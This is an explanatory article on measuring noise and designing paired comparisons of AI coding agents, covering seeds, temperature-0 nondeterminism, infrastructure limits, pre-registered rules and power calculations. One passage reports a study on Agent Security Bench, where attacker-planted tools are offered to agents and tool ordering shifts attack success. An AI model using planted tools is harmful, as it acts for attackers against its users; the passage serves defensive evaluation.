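# Checking a paired comparison of AI agents across seeds and models

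## What is compared, and why two identical runs differ

A paired comparison of AI agents measures how one change affects an agent's performance. The experimenter runs the agent on every task in a benchmark with and without the change, then compares the scores. The change can be a tool, a prompt, a safeguard or a new version of the software around the model. Developers use these comparisons to decide what to ship, and researchers use them to support claims that a method works.

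An *agent* is a language model together with its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. A *task* is one problem in the benchmark. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, including the scoring, and its *transcript* is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and score (many papers call roughly the same thing a "trajectory"). The comparison has two *arms*, a baseline without the change and a treatment with it. A *round* is one run at every task in an arm, and a benchmark score usually comes from a single round. A *seed* is a number that starts a random-number generator. It can control token sampling, the simulated world, the choice of tasks or model training, so "seed" alone is ambiguous.

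The following example is constructed: nobody has carried out the experiment, and its figures serve only to make the arithmetic visible. A team has a coding agent and wants to know whether a memory tool, which lets the agent write notes and look them up later in the same run, makes it solve more tasks. The benchmark holds 200 coding tasks, and hidden tests decide whether a run has solved its task. The team tries three models, A, B and C, with five runs per task in each arm, which makes 200 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 6,000 runs. For model A the share of tasks solved comes out like this:

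| Model A | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline arm | 49.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Treatment arm | 54.0% | 51.5% | 56.0% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% |

The memory tool is associated with an average gain of 4 points. A team that ran only one round could have reported a gain of 9 points (from the fifth round) or no gain (from the second).

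A reader of such a table can mistake either noise or an artefact for an effect. In the baseline arm alone, the best and worst rounds differ by 5.5 points even though nothing changed between them, and that is more than the difference between the arms. An artefact is a difference, or a lack of one, caused by the experimental setup rather than the change under test. Suppose the memory tool writes its notes to a folder that is kept after the run ends. From the second round on, the treatment arm would start each task with notes on how it went last time, and its score would rise for a reason that wouldn't benefit users of the tool. Adding runs reduces noise but doesn't remove an artefact, which recurs across runs and so looks more certain as the data accumulate.

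The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. Model A's baseline rounds have a standard deviation of 2.15 points, which is roughly how far a single round falls from the average. Averaging five independent rounds divides this by √5, so the mean of 50.0% has a standard error of 0.96 points. That figure covers only run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. The standard error for a claim about coding tasks in general must also include task-sampling noise, which arises because a different set of 200 equally good tasks could give a different score. If the tasks are a random draw, the two kinds of noise together give a single round a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. More rounds on the same tasks reduce only the run-to-run noise, which is the smaller of the two.

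A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range: the estimate plus or minus some multiple of the standard error. For a 95% interval, the multiple is 1.96 when the experimenter knows the standard error well, and 2.78 when it is estimated from only five rounds. Model A's baseline mean therefore has a run-to-run interval of 50.0 ± 2.7, or 47.3% to 52.7%. The 95% means that if the team repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The calculation does not guard against artefacts. If all five rounds came from a cache, for example, their results would be identical and the interval would have zero width.

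### How far repeated runs spread

Experimenters find about as much scatter as the constructed example shows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from GitHub in which the agent must repair the code and unit tests check the repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for agentic coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. One scaffold, nano-agent, was their own minimal program, which none of the models can have been trained on. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used in training DeepSWE-preview.

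They also varied the *temperature*, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next token. Each agent ran both at the temperature its model's developers suggest and at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Ten rounds for each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 transcripts.

Within a configuration, the best and the worst of the ten rounds lay between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, for instance, scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4% at its usual temperature. The means and standard deviations, in percentage points, were these:

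| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (SD 0.7) | 16.4 (SD 1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (SD 1.4) | 22.3 (SD 1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (SD 1.0) | 20.4 (SD 1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (SD 1.5) | 19.2 (SD 1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (SD 1.1) | 63.8 (SD 1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (SD 1.5) | 35.4 (SD 1.7) |

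A standard deviation of 1.5 points sounds harmless, but a comparison involves two scores, and the noise of both enters the difference. Two single rounds of one unchanged agent then differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, and a gap of 3 points or more turns up in about one such pair in six. Published improvements are often of that size. (Bjarnason and colleagues go on to tabulate how many rounds various improvements require.)

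The more surprising result, in the right-hand column, is that going to temperature 0 did not reduce the noise in any of the six pairs. In four of them the standard deviation rose, though the rise is weak evidence because ten rounds fix a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its size. Greedy decoding ought to reduce noise, but it did not do so on the two models the team served from its own machines or on Devstral-2, which it reached through the developer's hosted service. DeepSWE-preview also lost 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. Temperature 0 makes that model a much weaker agent, and a comparison run at that setting would apply to the weaker agent.

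Each token a model generates depends on all the text before it, so once two runs differ in one token, the probabilities of every later token differ too. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and found the first differing token within the first 1% of the transcript (their abstract gives a looser figure, the first few percent). For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the suggested temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it moved from token 9 to token 32. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) thus delayed the first difference by a sentence or two, in transcripts many thousands of tokens long.

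In one of their cases, the task was to add an iteration method to a class named Paginator in the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched inside a single file whose path it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

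This example illustrates how far apart two runs can end up, but it can't show that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, because each run could also have gone right or wrong at any later step. Testing that claim would mean resuming many runs from each side of the split and comparing their success rates.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text. It often doesn't, because computers store floating-point numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In another demonstration, adding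 eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals. A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for each token. The rounding differences usually don't matter, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is most probable.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the order of the additions changes because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that are identical to the last bit, and computing the next token from a prompt typically involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

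It identifies batching as the cause. A server processes requests from several users together, and the routines that do the sums (the *kernels*) divide the work differently for batches of different sizes. With a large batch, each core can add up one row of numbers from start to end. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a row among several cores and adds the partial sums afterwards. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. If all users sent the same requests again, the server would return the same answers. But a single user cannot control how busy the server is, so to that user the output appears to vary at random.

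*The Unseen Variable*, a commentary on the post, reports that in the laboratory's own test, the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 distinct texts in 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature 0. With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Hardware also affects results. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy under greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied between settings, but much less when the model calculated in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit.

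Deterministic inference helps reproduce a run, but a comparison with one run per task would still be unreliable. The treatment arm's prompt has to describe the memory tool, so the two arms read different text and their runs will diverge early even with deterministic kernels. A particular task may then change from failure to success because of an incidental difference in wording, such as "search" instead of "check", rather than because of memory. Repeating a deterministic run gives the same outcome every time, so it doesn't show what other outcomes a trivial change in wording would have produced.

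### Why the noise differs between agents and benchmarks

How large the noise is depends on how many tasks the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If *pᵢ* is the agent's chance of solving task *i*, and runs are independent, the score of one round over *N* tasks has the variance

Var = (1/*N*²) Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to the sum, and tasks it solves half the time add the most. In the constructed example, Model A's 2.15 points would result if 74 of the 200 tasks each had an independent 50% chance of being solved and the outcomes of the other 126 were certain.

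Real agents can have plenty of coin tosses. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, test coding assistants in sessions with a simulated user, on 16 scenarios with two user temperaments each. They ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on these 32 points, having picked it as a mid-range model that would expose the variance. It met the formal checks in all five runs on 15 points and in none on one. The remaining 16 went both ways. (Podivilov and colleagues speak of a small set of unstable points, but this is half the benchmark.)

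Their overall quality index still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. The index averages the formal checks with five scores from a language model acting as judge, and most of its variance came from the formal checks. By the formula above, the counts of successes imply a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for the share of points that meet the checks in one round. The overall index can thus be steady while results on individual tasks vary widely, and a team that compares two versions of an agent by the formal checks needs the standard deviation for those checks rather than the one for the index.

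Scores that aren't pass or fail behave similarly. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and scores them by the fraction of running time saved. Eight agents each completed three rounds of the benchmark's first version. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but much of this variation cancelled out over the 32 tasks, and the standard deviations of the overall scores were between 0.6 and 3.9 points.

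On a revised version, Liu and colleagues measured the noise from scoring alone by freezing the programs that the agents had submitted and scoring them twice more. The scores moved by about 1.5 points, partly because of timing and partly because ten of the 173 programs passed the correctness checks in one scoring and failed in the other. Fresh rounds varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Scoring would therefore account for about a third of Astra's variance, although Liu and colleagues note that this estimate is very rough because it rests on three rounds.

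The same GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, is at the steady end on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 50 OSWorld tasks in five rounds, changing only the task seed between rounds. On 48 of the 50 tasks the score, which allows partial credit, was identical all five times. The mean was 90.8, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. All of that deviation arose because one round failed two tasks that the other four solved, and so scored 87.62 instead of 91.62. When Aggarwal and colleagues sped up the exchange of actions and screenshots, the number of tasks with identical scores fell to 45. That is a small shift on a small benchmark, but the model and the tasks were the same, so even a noise figure for this agent may not hold when the software around it changes, and the constructed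 team would have to measure the noise in its own setup.

The number of action batches varied between runs, which suggests that the identical scores on 48 tasks did not come from a cache replaying the first run four times. On a spreadsheet task that called for tidying film titles, all five runs earned full credit, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. The longest run entered separate formulas for successive rows, while the shortest selected the whole column and filled it with a single formula.

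## Choosing the claim, the pairs and the order of runs

The constructed team's 6,000 runs could support several different conclusions about the memory tool, and each would need its own calculation. A team that chooses among them after seeing the scores will tend to choose the one that came out best, so it should write its claim down first. It has to decide about tasks, about models and about what counts as success:

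| Choice | The claim in the example | What the team must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| These tasks | The tool raises model A's score on these 200 tasks. | Runs |
| Tasks like them | The tool raises model A's score on coding tasks of this kind. | Tasks |
| These models | The tool helps models A, B and C. | Runs and tasks on each model |
| Models in general | The tool helps language models that write code. | Models |
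| Average success | A run with the tool is more likely to solve its task. | Runs |
| Reliability | With the tool, the agent solves more tasks five times out of five. | Several runs of every task |

The right-hand column gives the *unit of replication*, which is what the team must repeat independently for the claim to generalise over it. Running more tasks, for example, does not strengthen a claim about models the team never ran.

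Average success and reliability can change independently. Suppose again that model A has an even chance of solving each of 74 tasks, always solves another 63, and never solves the remaining 63. It solves 50% of the tasks in an average round, but only about 65 tasks, or 33%, in all five of five runs. If a tool made the model always solve half of the 74 uncertain tasks and never solve the other half, the average would stay at 50% and the five-out-of-five figure would rise to 50%. A user who runs the agent once on each task would gain nothing, but a user who needs to know which tasks to hand over to the agent would gain a lot.

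The claim also needs to state a minimum improvement. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends writing down the smallest improvement that would change the engineering decision. The hypothetical team chooses 3 points because the memory tool makes every run more expensive.

### Pairing by task

Both arms attempt the same 200 tasks, and the team subtracts the scores task by task. Tasks differ in difficulty far more than the arms differ in ability. Model A may fix a mistyped setting in 95% of runs and redesign a storage layer in 5%. If the memory tool raises these figures to 97% and 8%, the differences between the arms are 2 and 3 points, while the tasks are about 90 points apart. The subtraction removes the difficulty both arms share and leaves the effect of the tool plus run-to-run noise.

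If each arm had its own random set of 200 tasks, one arm could draw the easier set. With the mix of tasks assumed above and five rounds per arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms would be about 4.2 points, which is more than the gain the team wants to detect. Using the same tasks in both arms would reduce it to 1.4 points at best. It would be somewhat higher than that if the tool helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and the team wants to generalise to new tasks.

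Two runs with the same task name form a valid pair only if other conditions also match. Jarmak lists the repository revision, the installed dependencies, the agent's permissions, the time limit and the scoring. When she reviewed one of her own designs, she found that one arm received a transformed copy of the repository while the other received the original, so she gave up the planned pairing. The constructed team could make the same mistake by installing the memory tool in a new container image (the packaged file system in which the agent works) that also has newer versions of some libraries.

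Pairing by task does not determine how to pair individual runs within a task. The third baseline run on a task has no more in common with the third treatment run than with the fifth, unless the team has made the two third runs share something. Matching runs after looking at their outcomes would bias the comparison.

### Pairing by seed

Two runs can share their luck. In a simulated world, the experimenter can give both arms the same random events, so that neither meets more bad weather or more broken tools than the other. Statisticians call this *common random numbers*. With *n* seeds, each used once in both arms, and with *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for the outcomes with and without the change,

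Var(paired difference) = Var(independent difference) − (2/*n*) Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀).

Pairing by seed therefore makes the estimate less noisy when both arms tend to do well on the same seeds. It gains nothing if their outcomes are unrelated, and it makes the estimate noisier if one arm tends to do well on seeds where the other does badly.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing seeds in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which 100 households and a government all learn by trial and error. The study compared governments that could pay a universal basic income with governments that could not. It used each of 22 seeds for one training run of each kind, 44 runs in all, and repeated the comparison for three government objectives. Across seeds, the correlation between the outcomes of the two kinds of government ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

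When the government aimed at both output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. Pairing runs by seed gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for this effect. Ignoring the shared seeds in the same runs gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For output per head, pairing made the interval ten times narrower.

Gains this large are unlikely in an agent comparison. In TaxAI the seed controls the starting conditions, the shocks and the whole course of learning, and Sharma suspects that a given seed leads the economy into the same fiscal regime with or without basic income. Comparing two scaffolds around an already trained language model involves no retraining, so the seed controls much less.

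*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) uses a setup closer to an agent benchmark, in which a small model handles customer requests in a simulated back office whose tools sometimes fail, time out or return stale data. Sakib ran the model on 16 tasks under eight fault schedules, eight times per schedule. Before training, 33 to 38% of the variance in reward lay between schedules. If two arms respond to faults alike, giving them the same schedule removes that share from the variance of their difference, which reduces the variance as much as 50 to 60% more runs would. This is a favourable case because Sakib set the faults so that luck would matter and compared runs of one model. The gain would be smaller if one arm had a tool that changed how the agent copes with faults.

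If the simulator takes its random numbers from a single list, the arms meet different faults once the agents act differently, because one extra tool call in the treatment arm shifts every later draw. Sakib instead ties each draw to an event, identified by the tool, the record it touches and how many times that combination has come up. The second attempt to refund a given order then draws the same number in both arms, regardless of what the agent did in between or how it worded the request.

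Each round should use new fault schedules, shared by both arms, because a fixed schedule gives a precise result for only one arbitrary set of faults. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which compares planning methods, separates randomness in the world from randomness in token sampling. Its protocol gives every method the same 300 world seeds and repeats each with three sampling seeds, though the reported results use 40 world seeds and one sampling seed. For the constructed team, the arms have little randomness to share because a repository with hidden tests contains few random events.

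### Why equal sampling seeds rarely help

Both arms can also share a seed for token sampling, but this does little to match their token choices. The seed fixes a list of random numbers, which the sampler uses up as it picks tokens. If two agents assigned the same probabilities to every token, they would write the same text. But the arms read different prompts, so their transcripts diverge early, as the previous section explained. After that, the two runs apply the list to different sentences, and the random number used to pick a file name in one run may be used to pick a comma in the other.

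Setting a seed may not make a hosted model's output repeatable. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that the output varies even when the run's seed is passed to the model provider. The team can check whether its sampling seeds have any effect by comparing outcomes across the arms within each task. If the seeds have an effect, runs with equal seeds should agree more often than runs with different seeds. If they don't agree more often, the team should treat the runs as independent.

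*Coupled token generation* also controls how the random numbers are used to choose each token. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gumbel-Max sampler. This sampler draws a noise value for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum. Both models receive the same noise values at each position. If one model picks a token, and the other gives that token a higher probability and every other token a lower one, the other model will pick it too.

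If one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and another 70%, exactly one of them is right in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of paired answers under independent sampling. Under coupled sampling, this happens in only 10% of pairs, always in favour of the better model. The average difference is 10 points in both cases, but the coupled estimate is much less noisy. The number of discordant pairs (those where only one side succeeds) therefore depends on the coupling as well as the models, and a report that counts them should state how the tokens were sampled.

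Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this mainly on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. They needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error when comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions. The saving reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones. They found similar results on mathematics and short programming problems, but did not test agents that call tools over many steps.

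The memory-tool comparison meets some of the method's conditions because both arms use the same model and therefore the same vocabulary. The team would also need to control the sampler, which hosted services seldom allow. Even then, the noise values are tied to positions in the text, and once the two transcripts differ, the same position no longer represents a comparable point in both. For long agent runs, it is safer to let token sampling vary freely and rely on repeated runs.

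### Holding the rest of the setup equal

The arms should differ only in the change under test, so they should use the same model version, scaffold, token budget, time limit, hardware and number of simultaneous runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows that memory and processor limits alone can produce a difference larger than many published improvements.

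Anthropic ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends processor and memory amounts for each task. Anthropic tried six resource settings. The strictest killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, and the loosest set no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the loosest.

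Most of that gain came from the benchmark becoming easier, not from preventing crashes. Up to three times the recommended memory, the success rate changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could now install large packages and run heavy test suites. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

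The same memory limit may still affect the two arms differently. If the memory tool keeps its index inside the container, the treatment arm has less memory left for the task and will lose more runs to the limit. But giving extra memory to that arm alone could let its agent use methods that need more memory. The team can avoid both problems by running the tool outside the container, or by setting a limit for both arms that neither often reaches. Either way, it should count the killed runs in each arm. Anthropic recommends calibrating the range between the guaranteed amount and the point at which the container is killed so that scores do not change noticeably within it.

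Time limits need the same attention, because reading and writing notes takes time. Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's calibration method for version 4.0 and set a flat limit of eight hours per task, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. A tight limit is legitimate if users will face it too, but the claim then applies only to the tool under that limit.

The order in which a scaffold lists its tools is easier to overlook. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied its effect on Agent Security Bench, where each of 400 cases offers an agent some ordinary tools and one planted by an attacker. The benchmark stores the tool names in a Python set, whose order depends on a *hash seed*. Python picks a new seed for each process unless the experimenter fixes it. With the seed fixed, repeated runs on one server gave the same outcome in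 every case. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of the outcomes for Llama-3.1-8B, but the overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most 5 points because the changes largely cancelled out. One defence appeared to lower the attack rate by 4.5 points under one seed and by 1.8 points under another.

Sorting the list doesn't solve this. The attackers' tools all have names that begin with a capital letter, so they come first in a sorted list and last in a reversed one. With the sorted list, 193 attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 118 with the reversed list. Bounite and Iklassov shuffle the tools separately for each case, repeat the experiment with several shuffles and can use the same shuffles in both arms. The constructed team can do the same with the tools that both arms have, and insert the memory tool at a random position. If deployment will fix the order of the tools,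 that order is part of the claim and the team should test it directly.

Benchmarks also change while people use them. Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish three kinds of change, which apply to any comparison. If the agent's environment changes, for example through a new prompt or a different memory limit, the team has to run the trials again. If only the scoring program is corrected, the team just regrades the existing trials, and if only the documentation changes, the old results remain valid. In a paired comparison, any rerun or regrade has to cover both arms.

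### Interleaving the arms

Some conditions are outside the team's control. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models change without a change in their version identifiers. Anthropic's engineers have seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy periods slow the service, though they have not measured the effect formally. Suppose the memory tool does nothing and both arms would solve 54% of tasks. If the team runs the whole baseline arm on a day when slow service lowers its pass rate to 50%, and the tool arm on a normal day, the tool will appear to add 4 points.

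The remedy is to interleave the two arms' runs. For each model, 200 tasks and five rounds make 1,000 pairs of runs, with one run per arm in each pair. The team shuffles the pairs, tosses a coin within each to decide which arm goes first, and starts the second run soon after the first finishes. A slowdown one afternoon then affects both arms about equally. Strictly alternating the arms would be worse than tossing a coin, because the same arm would always go second and might benefit from something the first had left behind, such as a downloaded package.

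Both runs of a pair should use the same type of machine and, where possible, the same model server. Bounite and Iklassov found that two servers with identical settings could disagree on as many as 116 of 397 cases. The number of simultaneous runs should stay constant, and the runs should be spread over several days so that one bad day doesn't dominate the results. The team should record each run's start time, machine and reported model version so that it can check later for sudden changes in results.

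Interleaving runs exposes both arms to the same service conditions, but it can't make them equally sensitive to those conditions. If the memory tool lengthens runs, the treatment arm will hit more outages and time limits. The team can detect this by logging failures in each arm, and it has to decide beforehand how to handle these runs.

### Rules to fix before the first run

For the memory tool, the written plan could look like this:

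| Rule | The team's decision |
|---|---|
| Primary measure | Difference in the share of tasks solved, averaged over five rounds, for each model |
| Decision | Ship the tool if the gain is convincingly above 3 points |
| Retries | If the container or the model service fails for a reason outside the agent, repeat both runs of the pair once |
| Exclusions | If the repeat fails as well, drop the pair and report how many pairs each arm's failures removed |
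| Other failures | Count expired time limits, exceeded memory limits and malformed tool calls as unsolved |
| Stopping | Complete all five rounds, whatever the early ones show |
| Subgroups | Compare tasks that need changes in one file with tasks that need changes in several |

Retry rules can create an effect out of nothing. Suppose 5.8% of runs crash in both arms, the baseline counts each crash as a failure, and someone who is keen to see the new tool working reruns the crashed treatment runs until they finish. If those runs would otherwise succeed half the time, the treatment arm gains 2.9 points. (Anthropic's finding that most crashed runs were going to fail anyway suggests a smaller figure in practice.)

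Scoring rules can also count a failed run as a success. Bounite and Iklassov found runs in which the server had rejected every request and the benchmark reported an attack rate of 0%, as if the agent had resisted every attack. They score such runs as inconclusive. If the agent simply calls no tool, the run gets an ordinary score, because it did measure the agent's behaviour. *Belief-State Engine* likewise logs replies that the program cannot parse and has the agent take a default action instead of asking the model again, since a user would meet the same failures. Excluding too many runs can hide harm. For example, if the memory tool itself crashes the container, those crashes belong in its score.

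The stopping rule matters because early results are unstable. Model A's gain is 5.0 points after one round, 2.5 after two, 3.7 after three, 2.8 after four and 4.0 after five. A team that stopped as soon as the gain passed 3 points would stop after the first round and report a gain of 5.0. Even with a formal test, a team that checks at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time when the tool has no effect. Checking several subgroups also makes a false positive more likely, so a subgroup difference that someone noticed in the results is a hypothesis for the next experiment.

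A dated copy of the plan lets others check that the rules were set before the results were known. Sakib froze his protocol on 8 September 2026 and had two independent services timestamp it. He disclosed that one of the 14 training runs had finished before that date and that he had already looked at the final test tasks. Under one rule, sharing fault schedules during training had to raise the learning score by at least 0.03 on average and raise it for all three training seeds. The average gain was 0.037, but the score fell by 0.002 for one seed, so Sakib reported that the result did not meet the rule.

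Another of his rules required a gain of at least 5 points in recovering from faults, again with all three seeds positive. The result passed at 5.4 points, although its 95% interval ran from −1.0 to 12.2. Fixing a rule in advance prevents the experimenter from adjusting it to the result, but doesn't ensure that it is strict enough. The constructed team's "convincingly above 3 points" is too vague to be strict, and should require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 3.

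## How many tasks, runs and models are needed

The team in the constructed example wants the lower end of its 95% interval to be above 3 points. Whether 200 tasks and five rounds are enough depends on the standard error of the difference between the arms, and the team can work this out before it pays for the runs.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let *p*₁ be model A's chance of solving a particular task with the memory tool and *p*₀ its chance without it. The true difference on that task is *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀. The team can only estimate *d* from the difference between two success rates, each measured over *R* runs. A single run has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *R* independent runs has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*R*. The variances of the two success rates add, so the observed difference has mean *d* and variance [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)]/*R*.

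Task-sampling noise adds to this if the tool helps more on some tasks than on others. By the law of total variance, the observed difference on a randomly drawn task has a variance equal to the variance of *d* over tasks plus the average scatter around *d*. Averaging over *N* independently drawn tasks divides the whole by *N*:

Var(estimated effect) = (1/*N*) [Var(*d*) + (*m*₁ + *m*₀)/*R*]

Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks in the treatment and baseline arms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general form of the formula that allows a different number of runs in each arm.

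For the memory tool, suppose that Var(*d*) is 0.016, as it would be if the tool raised the chance of success by 44 points on 18 of the 200 tasks and did nothing on the other 182, for an average gain of 4 points. Suppose also that *m* is 0.09 in each arm, as it would be if 74 tasks had a 50% chance of success and the outcomes of the rest were certain. With one run per task in each arm, the variance is (0.016 + 0.18)/200 and the standard error is 3.1 points. The standard error falls to 1.6 points with five runs and 0.9 with unlimited runs.

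The formula assumes that tasks are independent. If 40 of the 200 come from one repository and succeed or fail together, the benchmark provides less information than 200 independent tasks would. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for the grouping.

### What the experiment can detect

The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real effect. At the 5% level, a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the estimate to exceed that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above it. An experiment therefore has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors.

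| Runs per task in each arm | Standard error, tasks of this kind | Detectable gain | Standard error, these 200 tasks only | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 | any |

(All figures are in percentage points. For a claim about these 200 tasks only, Var(*d*) drops out of the formula.)

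The team can distinguish these gains from zero, but its rule requires the lower end of the interval to exceed 3 points. For an 80% chance of meeting that rule, the true gain has to be 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 points. If the tool's true gain is 4 points, a team running five rounds has about a 70% chance of showing that the tool helps at all and about a 9% chance of meeting the rule. For an 80% chance of approving a tool with a true gain of 5 points, the team would need roughly 1,020 tasks at five runs each. It is much better to learn this beforehand, when the team can still find more tasks or decide that a gain distinguishable from zero, with a best estimate above 3 points, is good enough to ship.

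Miller works a similar example with 198 questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain. He finds that ten answers per question instead of one reduce the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (There seems to be a slip in the arithmetic. He sets the variance of the true difference at 1/9, but the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes gives 1/12, and the two figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8. The same slip affects his often useful benchmark of 969 questions for a 3-point difference, which should be about 727.)

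Calculations of this kind are reasonably accurate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many questions a comparison needs for 80% power, then measures the power at that number and finds 79.6 to 82.7%. But the normal approximation behind the factor 2.8 becomes unreliable when only a few tasks have different outcomes in the two arms. With one run per arm, a paired test uses only these discordant pairs, and the memory-tool example would have about 40 among its 200 tasks.

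*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds for coding agents, shows that a small benchmark can have too few discordant tasks to detect a difference. Five discordant tasks can't give a significant result even if all five favour the same scaffold, because chance alone would produce a unanimous outcome 6.25% of the time. On a set of 45 hard tasks, no difference of any size could be detected with 80% power at the observed rate of disagreement. The highest possible power was 62%, and a difference of 12.9 points had a 50% chance of detection. On 447 tasks, the detectable difference was 5.2 points, or 3.7 points for a model whose runs disagreed less often.

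### Why repetition helps a comparison more than a score

Opinions differ on whether repeated runs are worth their cost, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of outcome variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = Var(*p*) / (Var(*p*) + *m*)

For model A's baseline arm, the variance of a single outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of this, 0.09 is run-to-run noise and 0.16 lies between tasks, so the ICC is 0.64. Two runs then agree on 82% of tasks. An ICC near 1 means that repeated runs almost always agree, which can happen because the runs were never separate, for instance if a cache supplied all the responses. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that their comparison of pass rates by run label could not rule this out.

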